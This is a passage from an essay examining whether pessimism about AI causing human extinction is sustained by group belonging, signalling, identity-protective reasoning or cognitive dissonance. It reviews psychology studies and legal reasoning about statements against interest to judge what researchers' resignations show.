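Friends might also influence a belief by rewarding it. In *Socially adaptive belief*, the philosopher Dan Williams argues that people sometimes form beliefs because they unconsciously expect others to treat them better for holding them. Other people often reward beliefs with little evidence and punish reasonable ones. Someone who has learned this from experience may drift towards the rewarded belief without deciding to.

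Williams's hypothesis would explain how praise could make someone more alarmist, as Ng suspects, even if he is trying to be honest. But a pessimist in a sceptical department would expect punishment for his belief, so the hypothesis predicts that he would tend to lose it. If he keeps it, that is some evidence that he has other reasons for holding it.

Williams goes further in "Signalling, Commitment, and Strategic Absurdities". He starts from the idea of a costly signal, an act that shows commitment because it would not be worthwhile for someone who lacked the commitment. Groups want to know who will stand by them, and promises are easy to make. Holding a sensible belief doesn't show loyalty, because everyone holds it, loyal or not. But anyone who professes a belief that outsiders find absurd loses credibility with them, so only someone who means to depend on the group would profess it. Williams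 applies ideas about signalling to irrationality in politics in a podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on Political Misinformation, Self-Delusion, and Signalling*.

If AI pessimism works as a signal of loyalty to a group, the ridicule that its defenders cite as proof that nobody would choose the belief makes it worth choosing. A person could also signal loyalty by pretending to hold the belief. Those who think signalling shapes real beliefs usually answer that sincere people are more convincing and don't have to remember what they are supposed to think.

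Carvalho suggests that strange beliefs play a milder role, helping similar people find one another. Some people find it easier than others to entertain beliefs that seem weird to most. Someone who has enjoyed science fiction and abstract argument since school, for example, might be able to discuss human extinction without getting upset. He can guess that others who discuss it cheerfully will share his tastes. Carvalho's suggestion is theoretical, and he does not test it on any group.

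Outsiders also laugh at new beliefs that turn out to be true, which is a problem for both ideas. Most geologists dismissed continental drift for decades, and its few supporters were not advertising their loyalty to one another. To support the signalling hypothesis, a critic would have to show that pessimists admire a claim more because outsiders find it silly. One way to check this is to look at how pessimists' claims are changing. Prominent senators from both parties now take the danger seriously, so saying that AI might be dangerous no longer proves loyalty. If the hypothesis is right, members who want to prove theirs should be moving towards higher estimates and earlier dates than the evidence supports.

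A pessimist who suspects that his belief is a badge of group membership should hold it less confidently, though he needn't abandon it. If his friends would drop him for changing his mind, he would probably have kept the belief even if the evidence had turned against it. The fact that he still holds it is therefore weaker evidence that it is true than it would otherwise be.

### Shared suffering

Distress might strengthen a group more directly. The anthropologist Harvey Whitehouse and his colleagues have studied whether people who suffer together become unusually devoted to one another. In 2011 they surveyed 179 Libyans who had joined the uprising against Muammar Gaddafi. When they had to choose, nearly half of the front-line fighters felt more closely bound to their battalion than to their own families, compared with a smaller proportion of those in support roles. In later work, Whitehouse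 and colleagues linked shared suffering to group devotion among war veterans, football fans and martial artists.

The Libyan survey can't separate the effect of combat from the reasons people went to the front, since the men most attached to their friends may have been the first to volunteer. Brock Bastian, Jolanda Jetten and Laura Ferris avoided this problem in an experiment by randomly assigning small groups of strangers to painful tasks, such as holding their hands in icy water, or to painless versions of them. Those who had been in pain together felt closer afterwards and cooperated more in a game played for money. But the participants were students who were in pain for a minute or two, and the experiment measured how they treated one another, not their beliefs about the world.

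Two AI pessimists can be equally distressed but gain different amounts from it, depending on whether they share their distress with others. The accountant in the earlier example lies awake alone, and her distress brings her no closer to anyone. The safety researcher can talk about hers with friends who feel the same, which may strengthen those friendships.

Strong friendships among AI pessimists don't by themselves explain their pessimism. Soldiers can be devoted to their comrades and still think the war is a mistake. Shared suffering would make people cling to AI pessimism only if they would lose their friends by giving it up, and some communities are much more forgiving than others of members who change their minds.

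### Reading evidence as a member of a group

Dan Kahan, a professor of law and psychology at Yale, has studied what happens when people do stand to lose friends over a belief. He uses the term identity-protective cognition for weighing evidence in a way that protects one's standing in a group defined partly by the belief. Like Caplan, he starts from the premise that one citizen's opinion has little effect on policy, but he adds that people can lose friends who find their opinion about gun laws offensive.

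Dan Kahan's best-known experiment, run with Ellen Peters, Erica Cantrell Dawson and Paul Slovic, appears in "Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government". They tested how well 1,111 American adults handled numbers and asked about their politics. Some participants then saw the results of an invented skin cream trial.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
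| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

Only 75 percent of the patients who used the cream got better (223 of 298), compared with 84 percent of those who didn't (107 of 128). At a glance the cream seems to work, because 223 is by far the largest number. Other participants saw the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so that the cream did work.

The remaining participants saw the same four numbers in a table about gun control. The rows were now cities that had or hadn't banned carrying concealed handguns in public, and the columns showed whether crime had gone down or up. The table again had two versions, one in which the ban appeared to reduce crime and one in which it appeared to increase it.

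With the skin cream, people who were good with numbers were more likely to get the right answer, whichever version they saw. With gun control, getting the right answer also depended on politics. Liberals did better when the numbers showed that the ban reduced crime, and conservatives did better when the numbers showed that it increased crime. People who were poor with numbers were about 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer when it fit their politics than when it didn't. Among people who were good with numbers, the gap was about 45 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that people who were good with numbers accepted the obvious answer when it suited their side and did the arithmetic when it didn't.

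If that is right, the intelligence of many AI pessimists gives outsiders little reassurance, because clever people, including clever optimists, would be better at defending what their friends believe.

Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand argued in 2020 that experiments of this kind often can't show that political motives are at work. Liberals and conservatives differ in their loyalties, but they also differ in what they already believe about guns. Someone who has read ten studies showing that gun bans reduce crime has good reason to scrutinize an eleventh that shows the opposite, even if he has no political loyalties. To isolate the motive, researchers would have to separate people's loyalties from their earlier beliefs, and most experiments had not done so.

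The claim that clever people are more prone to politically motivated reasoning has also fared badly. Michael Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand tested it in a large random sample chosen to represent the US population, and in 2023 they reported no association between numerical ability and such reasoning. Their result leaves open whether people protect their identities at all, but it removes the main reason for thinking that intelligent people do so more than others. Critics of AI pessimism who say that its followers are too clever for their own good should stop relying on the earlier research.

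Both criticisms help pessimists. A safety researcher who finds fault with a reassuring study may be protecting her place among her friends, or she may have read a lot of evidence that points the other way, and we can't tell which from her criticism alone. The theory also applies only if a group treats the belief as a mark of membership. American political parties don't yet treat AI pessimism that way, since Cruz is a conservative Republican and Bernie Sanders, who has been working on a bill to pause AI development, is a left-wing independent. If identity-protective cognition affects AI pessimists, it probably does so within their own small community.

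### When the doubters leave

A group can also become more extreme even if none of its members change their minds. In his 2007 essay "Evaporative Cooling of Group Beliefs", Eliezer Yudkowsky compared this to cooling a gas by letting its fastest atoms escape, which lowers the average energy of those that remain. He thought that when a group suffers a scandal or a failed prediction, the members with the most doubts leave first, which raises the group's average conviction.

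Suppose ten people meet to discuss AI. Four of them put the chance of extinction at 10 percent, four at 50 percent and two at 90 percent, so the average is 42 percent. If the four least worried get bored and stop coming, the average among the remaining six is 63 percent. A newcomer who took the group's average as the informed view would now be much more worried than one who had joined earlier, although the evidence had not changed. The people at 50 percent, who used to be in the middle, are now the sceptics and may leave next.

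Yudkowsky, himself a pessimist, saw this danger before most of his critics did. He suggested that groups should be slow to expel even their more annoying dissenters, because an extreme dissenter makes milder disagreement seem acceptable. Pessimists may or may not have followed this advice well, and a community can still have a bias it knows about.

Neither the people who leave in this example nor those who stay are deceiving themselves, so evaporative cooling doesn't support the charge of motivated belief. But it does make the fear of well-informed people weaker evidence of danger, because people who think the danger is small seldom spend their careers studying it. A survey of safety researchers will find a lot of pessimism even if everyone who looked into the question did so fairly.

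Critics of particular pessimists often overlook that people may join a group because they already share its beliefs. Hamiel (2026), in *Human Extinction and the AI Psychosis Factory*, finds Evan Hubinger's high estimate of the chance of extinction unsurprising because Hubinger used to work at Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute. His colleagues there may have influenced him, but people who already fear AI are also much more likely to apply for a job at such an institute. His employment history doesn't show which explanation is correct.

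Nathan Hamiel, who writes about the risks of new technology, published his essay a week after Coxon resigned. Most of it is about why people are drawn to the idea of extinction. He thinks films and novels about murderous robots give people a false sense that they understand the danger, and that pessimists then hear mainly from other pessimists. Those with a following are also subject to what he calls audience capture, producing more alarming material because it gets more attention. He cites the title of a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

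Hamiel supports these claims with examples but no measurements, and the claims don't all apply to the same people. Almost everyone has seen films about dangerous robots, so the films can't explain why one engineer expects extinction and a colleague doesn't. Audience capture may affect authors and people who post online, but it can't affect the many pessimists who have no audience. It also most strongly affects what people say in public, and a frightening title may reflect a publisher's marketing as much as the authors' state of mind. The remark about bubbles is the most plausible of the three. Some of Coxon's colleagues shared his fears, but they also knew more about the latest systems than almost anyone else, so the same bubble gave him unusually good evidence.

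### The earliest pessimists

Pessimists have a good reply to all these accounts, which is that somebody had to believe AI might kill everyone before a community could form around that belief. The first pessimists could not have adopted it to please a group that didn't exist yet, and they had no reason to expect it would ever bring them jobs or admirers.

*The AI Doomers*, an episode of the podcast The Last Invention, traces the present debate to the Extropians, a group of futurists who formed in the 1980s and talked through an early online forum. They were extremely optimistic about technology and thought it would redefine what it meant to be human. Yudkowsky joined their discussions as a teenager in the 1990s and at first wanted to bring about superintelligent machines as soon as possible.

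This partly supports the reply, because those who became afraid were disagreeing with the mood of their own group and giving up a future they had looked forward to. But they still had a group. The Extropians were used to holding beliefs that other people found bizarre, and they took claims about superintelligence seriously when hardly anyone else did. Someone who noticed a huge danger that the others had missed might have expected to impress them. Even so, a wish to impress optimists is an odd explanation for a belief that spoiled their hopes.

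The reply applies directly to only a few people, since most pessimists joined after a community had formed. But if arguments persuaded the first pessimists, the belief did not begin as a sign of group membership, whatever sustains it now. Later pessimists may be right to rely on the same arguments, even if some of them also wanted friends. The reply also applies to people like Bengio, who was already famous when he changed his mind and had little need of the community's approval.

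### Disagreement within and beyond the community

Pessimists also point out that they argue among themselves in public, which people don't do when a belief is a test of loyalty. Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent and Marcus Williams's 70 percent differ widely. When Valentine suggested on LessWrong that people should reconsider if 2028 is quiet, readers disputed the date. Bengio has criticised confident predictions of doom.

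Open disagreement is good evidence that the community doesn't demand any particular number, but weaker evidence that members can believe whatever they like. Theologians in strict churches also argue constantly, within limits they all accept, and people who disagree about whether the risk is 10 or 70 percent agree that it should govern policy. A better test would be what happens to someone who lowers her estimate from 50 percent to 1 percent and says so. The belief is a condition of membership if she then has to find new friends and a new job, even if nobody intended that, but not if she keeps her friends and her employer still values her work.

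Finally, optimists have groups of their own. An engineer at an AI company has colleagues who believe in what they are building, and he might find it hard to tell them that it could kill their children. In an essay from a research group at Boston University, Kumar, Themelis and colleagues argue that the industry's leaders have probably come to believe their own hype. They are equally critical of left-leaning intellectuals who oppose AI. They write that in some of those circles, being against AI signals moral seriousness, and anyone who disagrees can expect a pile-on. The arguments they have in mind are mostly about unreliable chatbots, electricity and copyright, so these critics aren't necessarily pessimists in the sense used here.

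Kumar and colleagues add that it is often reasonable to accept what the people around you think, especially if they know more than you do. A junior researcher who defers to her supervisor, whether he is pessimistic or optimistic, needn't be seeking his approval. But her agreement adds little to the evidence for his view. If 50 people in a laboratory believe something because the same two colleagues do, the 52 believers provide little more evidence than those two would alone.

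The research on communes, converts, soldiers and political partisans did not include AI pessimists, so it shows only that groups can sustain costly beliefs in these ways. A direct test would follow people as they enter the community. The organisers of a training programme like the one in Berkeley could ask applicants for their estimates of the risk from AI before selecting any, and ask again a year later. They could also record which arguments each person had studied and how many friends each had made in the community. If two people had read the same things but the one with more friends there had become more worried, friendship would be the more likely cause. To make the comparison fair, the organisers would have to choose at random among equally good applicants and keep in touch with those they turned away.

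## How having paid for a belief can strengthen it

An engineer who gives up a fortune because she fears AI has a new reason to keep fearing it. If the danger is small, she gave up the money for nothing, which would be painful to admit. Critics can therefore argue that the losses pessimists cite in their own defence help to strengthen their belief and keep them from changing their minds.

### Cognitive dissonance

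This argument draws on the psychologist Leon Festinger's 1957 theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uncomfortable when two of their thoughts conflict and often relieve the discomfort by changing one of them. "I resigned because of the danger" and "the danger is small" can both be true, but a woman who thinks both may have to conclude that she behaved foolishly. Since she can't undo the resignation, she can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the danger is large after all.

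*Cognitive Dissonance*, by Buttlar, Solovjeva and colleagues, describes the experiment that made the theory famous. In 1959 Festinger and James Carlsmith gave people a boring task, then paid some of them $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that it was interesting. Those who had lied for $1 were more likely to say afterwards that the task was interesting. Festinger thought this was because $20 is a good enough reason to tell a small lie, whereas someone who lies for $1 feels better believing it wasn't quite a lie.

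Effort justification means valuing something more because one has suffered or given something up for it. According to dissonance theory, this happens because a person who has given up a lot for something disappointing can feel better by finding merits in it.

### Paying to join a group

People who went through a harsh initiation to join a club often think highly of it, but this may only be because those who didn't much want to join stayed away. Aronson and Mills avoided this problem in *The Effect of Severity of Initiation on Liking for a Group* (1959) by assigning people to initiations at random.

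Their participants were 63 college women who had volunteered for discussions about the psychology of sex. The experimenter told each woman that she would join a group that had been meeting for several weeks. A third of the women joined without any test. Another third first had to read aloud five mild words, such as "virgin" and "petting". The rest had to read aloud 12 obscene words and two vivid descriptions of sex from novels, while the experimenter, a man, watched for blushing and hesitation.

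Each woman then listened through headphones to what she thought was the group's live conversation. It was a recording that the researchers had made as dull as they could. Three students talked haltingly about sexual behaviour in the lower animals, contradicted one another and left sentences unfinished. The woman then rated the discussion on nine scales and the group's members on eight, each from 0 to 15. The average ratings were as follows.

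| | No initiation | Mild initiation | Severe initiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The discussion | 8.9 | 9.1 | 10.8 |
| The group's members | 11.2 | 11.2 | 12.2 |

The women who had read out the obscene material thought more highly of the discussion, and the difference was statistically significant. They also rated the members about a point higher, but the difference between their ratings and those of the women with the mild initiation was not significant. The experimenter had told the women that the other members joined before the test existed, so the women had no reason to feel the closeness that develops between people who suffer together.

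But the groups differed in more than embarrassment. The British Psychological Society's *The initiation ceremony experiments* (2015) lists several other possible explanations. The obscene passages might have aroused the women or made them more curious about the group. The women might have been relieved that the discussion was so tame, or found it pleasant by contrast with the passages. They might also have been pleased with themselves for passing the test.

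Gerard and Mathewson designed *The effects of severity of initiation on liking for a group* (1966) to rule out such explanations. They told people who wanted to join a discussion club that they had to take an objectivity test. The experimenters sprayed them with perfume, showed them modern paintings, played them the sound of a gunfight and gave them three electric shocks. Half received weak shocks, and the rest received shocks that most of them called extremely unpleasant. Everyone then heard a worthless discussion about cheating in college.

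| Rival explanation | What Gerard and Mathewson did | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual arousal or curiosity | Used electric shocks, and a discussion that was not about sex | Stronger shocks still led to higher ratings |
| Relief or contrast | Gave the same shocks to people who thought they were only taking part in a psychology experiment | Stronger shocks did not make these people like the group more |
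| Pleasure at passing the test | Told some people that they had passed and others that they had failed | People who heard that they had passed gave lower ratings |

This is good evidence that people liked the group more because they had suffered to get into it. Later experiments have given mixed results. *Effects of Initiation Severity and Interest on Group Attitudes* (1974) reports that a severe initiation made women like the group's members more but did not have this effect on men. In Kamau's *What does being initiated severely into a group do?* (2013), people who had a severe initiation identified with the group no more than those who had a mild one. Her initiation consisted of subtraction problems, which the British Psychological Society's article dismisses as nothing like a real ordeal. That objection doesn't apply to studies of real fraternities, whose initiations can be brutal. *Cults,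 Conscripts, and College Boys*, a commentary that reviews research from outside psychology, reports that hazing did not predict greater solidarity in studies that followed fraternity members over time.

The classic experiments were also small. In Aronson and Mills's study, overall ratings from women who had severe and mild initiations differed by about 0.7 standard deviations. With 21 women in each group, the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1, which is negligible, to about 1.4, which is very large. The 1966 study is difficult to repeat on a larger scale because experimenters can no longer give people painful shocks as an initiation into a discussion club.

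Even if the effect is real, these experiments found it only in how much people liked a group. Participants didn't have to judge whether a factual claim was true. For AI pessimism, the results most directly suggest that someone who gives up a lot to work on AI safety may become fonder of her colleagues and more attached to the cause. Those attachments could make it harder for her to change her mind, but they would bias her estimate less directly than critics usually suppose.

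### The flood that did not come

Festinger's best-known evidence about belief comes from a field study. In *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), he, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter described a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago who believed that extraterrestrials sent her messages. According to the messages, a flood would devastate North America on December 21, 1954, and flying saucers would rescue her followers the day before. The three psychologists and several paid observers joined the group by pretending to believe.

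In their account, the group made little effort to win converts before the date and turned most reporters away. Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's chief followers, had already lost his job at Michigan State University for promoting her teachings. No saucer came, and early on the morning of the 21st Martin announced a new message that God had called off the flood because the group had spread so much light. Her followers then telephoned the newspapers. The authors concluded that people who have committed themselves deeply to a belief, and have fellow believers to support them, may hold it more firmly after events disprove it, and may seek converts to reassure themselves.

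Much of this account now looks unreliable. Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, compared the book with the researchers' newly available notes and with magazines of the time. He found that the group had been recruiting for months. Laughead had published the prophecy in a magazine in September 1954 and promised a book of Martin's teachings. Days before the flood was due, Riecken noted that newspaper publicity had led to "a great deal of proselytizing". Laughead and others also worked hard to persuade five visiting teenagers that they were among the 144,000 people who would be saved. The calls to newspapers after the date therefore weren't a sudden change from secrecy to preaching. Newspapers had also been mocking the group, which gave its members an ordinary reason to tell their side.

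The group soon broke up. An observer who visited on Christmas Day saw no recruiting. In 1955 Martin told a flying-saucer magazine that she hadn't really expected a physical rescue. She then taught new followers for decades, but Kelly found no defence of the failed prophecy in the 24 volumes of her teachings that those followers later compiled. Festinger also contradicted himself. The 1956 book counted only eight heavily committed people among the 33 who attended meetings in Michigan, but a year later he wrote that the whole group of 25 to 30 had believed completely.

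The researchers also influenced the group they were supposed to be observing. Martin had come to regard Riecken as a spiritual figure and called him Brother Henry. When the saucers failed to arrive, Riecken ridiculed her first attempt to explain it and walked out of the house. Laughead followed him, and Riecken said he was struggling with his faith and asked for help. Laughead replied that he had given up just about everything and had no way back. "I can't afford to doubt," he said. Riecken went back in and announced that his doubts had gone. Martin was visibly cheered and wrote the message about the cancelled flood.

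Laughead had recently lost his job, and his speech supports critics of costly beliefs because it is evidence that a believer can feel trapped by what he has given up. But he was trying to comfort someone who had begged him for reassurance, and people in that position often claim to be more certain than they are, though he may have meant what he said. The speech also doesn't show how long feeling trapped kept him believing.

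Some of the original case still holds. Members kept their belief for a few days after the date had passed. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife, Lillian, ever formally recanted, and in May 1955 they waited for another saucer, though a different psychic had predicted that one. Laughead told the same magazine that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted". Kelly takes this as backing down, but Laughead may instead have been reinterpreting the prediction to avoid admitting it was wrong, as dissonance theory would lead us to expect.

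The claim that a failed prophecy made the group more fervent does not hold up. Kelly cites research on other groups that suggests the opposite. A Baha'i sect whose predicted apocalypse didn't happen lost members and enthusiasm, and Jehovah's Witnesses became less successful at winning converts after their predicted dates passed. He also argues that scholars have overestimated how often such groups survive, because groups that collapse are harder to find and study.

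The case of Martin's followers therefore doesn't support critics who expect AI pessimists to become more fanatical whenever a forecast fails. A clear failure seems more likely to shrink a group than to make it more fanatical. But few AI pessimists have predicted anything as definite as a flood on a particular day, so most can expect ambiguous evidence, which is easier to explain away.

### The 2024 replication

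The largest test of dissonance theory so far was also disappointing for its defenders. In *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024) repeated the kind of experiment psychologists had used most often to study the theory. In this method, which grew out of the $1 and $20 study, researchers induce people to argue against their own opinion and see whether the opinion changes. Most researchers had come to think the opinion would change only if people felt free to refuse, because otherwise they could tell themselves they had no choice.

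The team recruited 4,898 people at 39 laboratories in 19 countries and analysed the answers of 3,822. Most laboratories used an increase in tuition fees as the unpopular policy. One group of students was told they could choose whether to write in favour of it, a second was simply told to do so, and a third was free to refuse but wrote about other matters. All of them then rated their support for the policy from 1 to 9.

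| Group | Average support afterwards |
|---|---|
| Argued for the policy, free to refuse | 2.60 |
| Argued for the policy, simply told to | 2.66 |
| Wrote about other matters | 2.14 |

Students who argued for the policy ended up about half a point more favourable to it than those who didn't. Being free to refuse made no difference, although the students clearly noticed how much freedom they had. The effect of that freedom was −0.03 standard deviations in the replication, compared with 2.4 in the original 1983 experiment, which had ten people in each group.

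It is unclear why arguing for the policy made people like it more. Those who argued for it felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than those who wrote about something else, as dissonance theory predicts. But among students who were free to refuse, those who felt worse ended up less favourable to the policy, which is hard to explain if they changed their minds to relieve the discomfort. A simpler explanation is that people who spend a few minutes thinking of reasons for something find some of them convincing.

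Other psychologists have defended the role of choice. One group pointed out that, among the students who argued for the policy, those who said they felt freer changed their minds more. As Buttlar and colleagues recount, the replication team answered in *When Replication Fails* (2024) that its critics had devised their explanations after seeing the results. Buttlar and colleagues think the replication's result casts doubt on this experimental method but does not refute the theory.

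The result from Vaidis and colleagues bears on the initiation experiments because Aronson and Mills used the same theory to explain theirs. They even stressed to each woman that she didn't have to take the embarrassment test. If freedom to refuse matters less than psychologists thought, suffering may still make people value things more, but the usual explanation of why it does needs revising. The replication did not test effort justification itself, since its students typed for five minutes at most, felt at most mild discomfort and did not join anything. It also shows that a dramatic effect found in a few dozen people can disappear when a few thousand are tested.

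### Holding to a public stand

People may also feel bound by what they have said, even if they lost little by saying it. Ng calls this "commitment and consistency bias" in The Batch. It could keep people from retreating once praise had made them more alarmist. It can't by itself explain why they became more alarmist, because someone who wants to be consistent with a mild warning should keep giving mild warnings.

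Ng doesn't distinguish here between what people say and what they believe. A professor who has told a newspaper that AI may kill everyone might come to doubt it and keep quiet to avoid looking foolish. That would make her insincere, but her belief would have changed with the evidence. Ng's claim supports the charge of motivated belief only if the professor's public statement also affects what she thinks in private.

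The tuition experiment gives some reason to think that arguing for a belief could strengthen it. The students hadn't chosen their side, but arguing for it moved their opinions slightly, and a pessimist who writes essays and gives interviews rehearses his arguments far more often. But the researchers measured opinions right after the writing, so the change may not have lasted. The students were also arguing against what they believed. A pessimist who repeats what he already thinks has less room to persuade himself, though he may become more certain.

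In a 1976 study of escalation of commitment, Barry Staw asked business students to divide research money between parts of a company. Students who had chosen a part that later did badly gave it more money than students who had inherited someone else's choice. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) found partial support for Staw's conclusions about personal responsibility. But these are decisions about money, and a manager can keep funding a failing division while privately expecting it to fail.

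Public commitments don't bind everyone. Bengio had spent his career promoting the technology he came to fear, and he reversed himself publicly. Optimists have taken public stands too. Ng told his readers that he had also written about the harm of exaggerated fears in the previous year's Halloween issue, so he too would find it embarrassing to change his mind. One could test his claim by comparing how quickly well-known pessimists and optimists revise their published estimates when the evidence goes against them, and by checking whether people who have never published an estimate revise theirs faster.

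### Forming a belief and keeping it

Most AI pessimists who made sacrifices did so because they already believed in the danger, so the sacrifices can't have created the belief. This is a good answer to anyone who says that pessimists believe in the danger because of what they have given up. But a sacrifice can still affect whether a person keeps the belief. Suppose a researcher at an AI company goes through the following year.

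| Month | What happens | Her estimate of the chance of catastrophe | What could bias her |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | She studies the arguments and becomes worried | 30 percent | Fear, or a wish to agree with people she admires |
| April | She gives a newspaper interview about the danger | 30 percent | Also, having argued for her view and wanting to stay consistent |
| June | She resigns and loses valuable stock | 30 percent | Also, wanting the sacrifice to have been worthwhile |
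| December | A new safety method works far better than she expected, and a fair reading would bring her down to 15 percent | 25 percent | All of these, and the fear of losing new friends |

Neither the interview nor the resignation can explain why she reached 30 percent in January. In December she moved her estimate in the right direction but not far enough, and any of the biases in the last column could be the reason. If her estimate had instead risen to 40 percent in July without new evidence, the resignation would be an obvious possible cause, but so would any new colleagues who were more pessimistic than she was.

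Many people make sacrifices in stages, so the order is less clear. Someone who puts the risk at 5 percent might move across the country for a short, badly paid fellowship in AI safety, and reach 50 percent only after a few months there. The move can't have caused her initial worry, but it could have contributed to the later increase. Of the pessimists, she most resembles the women in the initiation experiment, who went through the initiation before they heard what the group was like.

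A past sacrifice also changes the net cost of a belief. Suppose the lost stock was worth 3 points to the researcher in the table. When she was deciding whether to resign, those 3 points belonged to C, the costs of acting on her belief. By December she can't get the stock back whatever she believes, so it is no longer a cost of continuing to believe. If she would also suffer 2 points of regret on concluding that she had left for nothing, that regret is a reason to keep the belief, and its 2 points belong to A, the losses from giving the belief up. The net cost of her belief has therefore fallen by 5 points (3 + 2).

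This is awkward for the costly-belief reply, which works best for people who got little in return for their pessimism. On Festinger's theory, these people also have the most to justify, like the participants who lied for $1. If the small-town accountant has stopped saving for her old age, she has no admiring friends to make up for it, so she may have a greater need than the safety researcher in San Francisco to believe that the danger is real. The evidence for this is shaky, however. Kamau rewarded some participants after their initiation, which should have left them with less to justify, but on average they identified with the group more than the others did.

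A sacrifice can also give people a motive to abandon a belief. A researcher who misses her old salary has a motive to decide that the danger has passed, so she can return to her job. And if she left because of a 30 percent risk, a later fall to 15 percent doesn't show that leaving was a mistake. Someone who resigned after telling everyone that catastrophe was certain would find it much harder to defend his decision this way, so the pressure to justify a sacrifice should be greatest among the most confident pessimists.

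Someone about to make such a sacrifice can take a simple precaution. Before resigning in June, the researcher could write down what evidence would lower her estimate to 15 percent, and give the note to a friend who doesn't share her fears. If the new safety method met those conditions in December and she still said 25 percent, she would have to explain what had changed since she wrote the note.

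## What a sacrifice is evidence of

A resignation, such as Jacob Coxon's from Anthropic, can be strong evidence that someone means what he says, weak evidence that he has no ulterior motive for believing it, and almost no evidence that he is right.

### From cost to sincerity

A costly signal works because a pretender loses more by sending it than a sincere person does. Suppose a man says that AI will probably kill everyone before he retires, and gives his pension savings to charity. If he sincerely puts the chance at 80 percent, he sees only a one in five chance of needing the money, so savings worth 100 points to a pretender are worth about 20 to him. If each of them values being believed at 50 points, the gift is worthwhile for the believer but not for the pretender, so a man who makes it is probably sincere. If being believed were worth 150 points, perhaps because it brought fame or a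 better job, both would give the money away, and onlookers couldn't tell from the gift whether a man was sincere.

The size of a sacrifice therefore matters less than the difference in how hard it is for a believer and a pretender to make. Coxon's indifference to the money made his loss poor evidence against a motive, but a man who sincerely doubts that he will live to spend his money would be expected to feel that indifference. Signing an open letter is weaker evidence of sincerity, since it is about as easy for a pretender as for a believer.

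The anthropologist Joseph Henrich was more interested in how such acts affect the people who see them. In 2009 he proposed that because people learn most of what they believe from others, they protect themselves against liars by looking for "credibility-enhancing displays", acts that a person would be unlikely to perform unless he believed what he was saying. A man who says that an unfamiliar mushroom is safe is more convincing if he eats one. He needn't be trying to impress anyone, and if he believes what he says, he doesn't think he is sacrificing anything.

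Jonathan Lanman and Michael Buhrmester later found that Americans who remembered their parents acting on their religion were more likely to believe in God. Believers may remember such behaviour better, so the study doesn't prove that it caused the belief, but the finding fits Henrich's theory. If he is right, resignations by AI researchers should persuade people more than essays do. They would persuade people just as well if the researchers were mistaken, because resigning shows only that the researchers believe what they say.

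American courts rely on similar reasoning. They usually exclude hearsay, which is testimony about what someone said outside court, because that person may have lied, misremembered or seen things wrongly, and nobody can cross-examine them. Federal Rule of Evidence 804(b)(3) makes an exception for statements against interest by people who can't or won't testify. In 1994, the rule required the statement to be so damaging to the speaker's money, property or legal position that a reasonable person wouldn't have made it "unless believing it to be true".

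In *Williamson v. United States* (1994), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how far this trust should extend. Police had found 19 kilograms of cocaine in a car that Reginald Harris had rented. Harris admitted transporting it but said that it belonged to Fredel Williamson, and he later refused to testify. The trial judge let a drug agent repeat Harris's statements in court. The Supreme Court held that the exception covered only the remarks that damaged Harris himself. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that a good way to lie is to mix falsehoods with damaging truths, and that Harris might have hoped for a shorter sentence if he blamed someone more important. Four justices would not have trusted even his admissions, partly because the police had caught him with the drugs and he had little left to hide.

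By this reasoning, Coxon's resignation isn't evidence for everything in his post. He probably gave up little more by adding that senior people admit to more fear in private, so that claim needs separate evidence. TechCentral.ie's *So, we're back to 'AI killing us all'* provides some by quoting two researchers who stayed at Anthropic, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks. Both wrote that people who build AI really do think it could cause human extinction.

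Some warnings about AI may not be against the speaker's interest. In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour shares Ng's view that warnings of extinction can attract investors, and adds that they haven't hurt the AI business. This is a good reason not to treat an executive's warning as a confession, although the business might have grown faster without the warnings. The argument is weaker against Hubinger, who also wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Alignment, which means making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, is his own division's job. Investors have less reason to like a powerful product when its makers admit they don't know how to control it.

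The federal exception doesn't mention ridicule, but New Jersey's version also covers statements against a person's "social interest", according to New Jersey Courts, so a judge there could give weight to a remark likely to expose the speaker to ridicule. A computer scientist who predicted extinction in 2010 would meet that standard more easily than one who predicts it now that senators agree.

Some readers dismissed Coxon's post as publicity or as an attempt to raise the value of AI companies. In *They really do think AI might kill everyone* (September 2026), the software engineer Sean Goedecke replies that Eliezer Yudkowsky has been publishing papers since at least 2008 arguing that superintelligent AI could destroy all human life. He adds that Yudkowsky and others spelled out their beliefs when the subject was still science fiction, and concludes that they have "earned the right to be treated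 as sincere".

The dates are good evidence, because nobody who wanted to inflate a stock-market flotation in 2026 would have started in 2008, before the companies existed. But this record supports only the people who built it up, and it is little evidence about a founder who first mentioned extinction in 2023. Goedecke also uses "AI researcher" to mean roughly anyone who thinks AI might kill everyone, so his claim that AI researchers believe this doesn't cover the many people who work on AI and aren't afraid of it.

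Several critics already accept that pessimists are sincere. Salvaggio (2025), in *The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics*, compares attending a conference on the subject to sitting through a service of someone else's faith. He found the experts there well-meaning but thought their evidence flimsy. The science writer Philip Ball, in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), thinks Coxon left Anthropic because he was truly worried and Hubinger gave his estimate of more than 10 percent in good faith. Ball objects that hardly anyone asked Hubinger how he had reached it.

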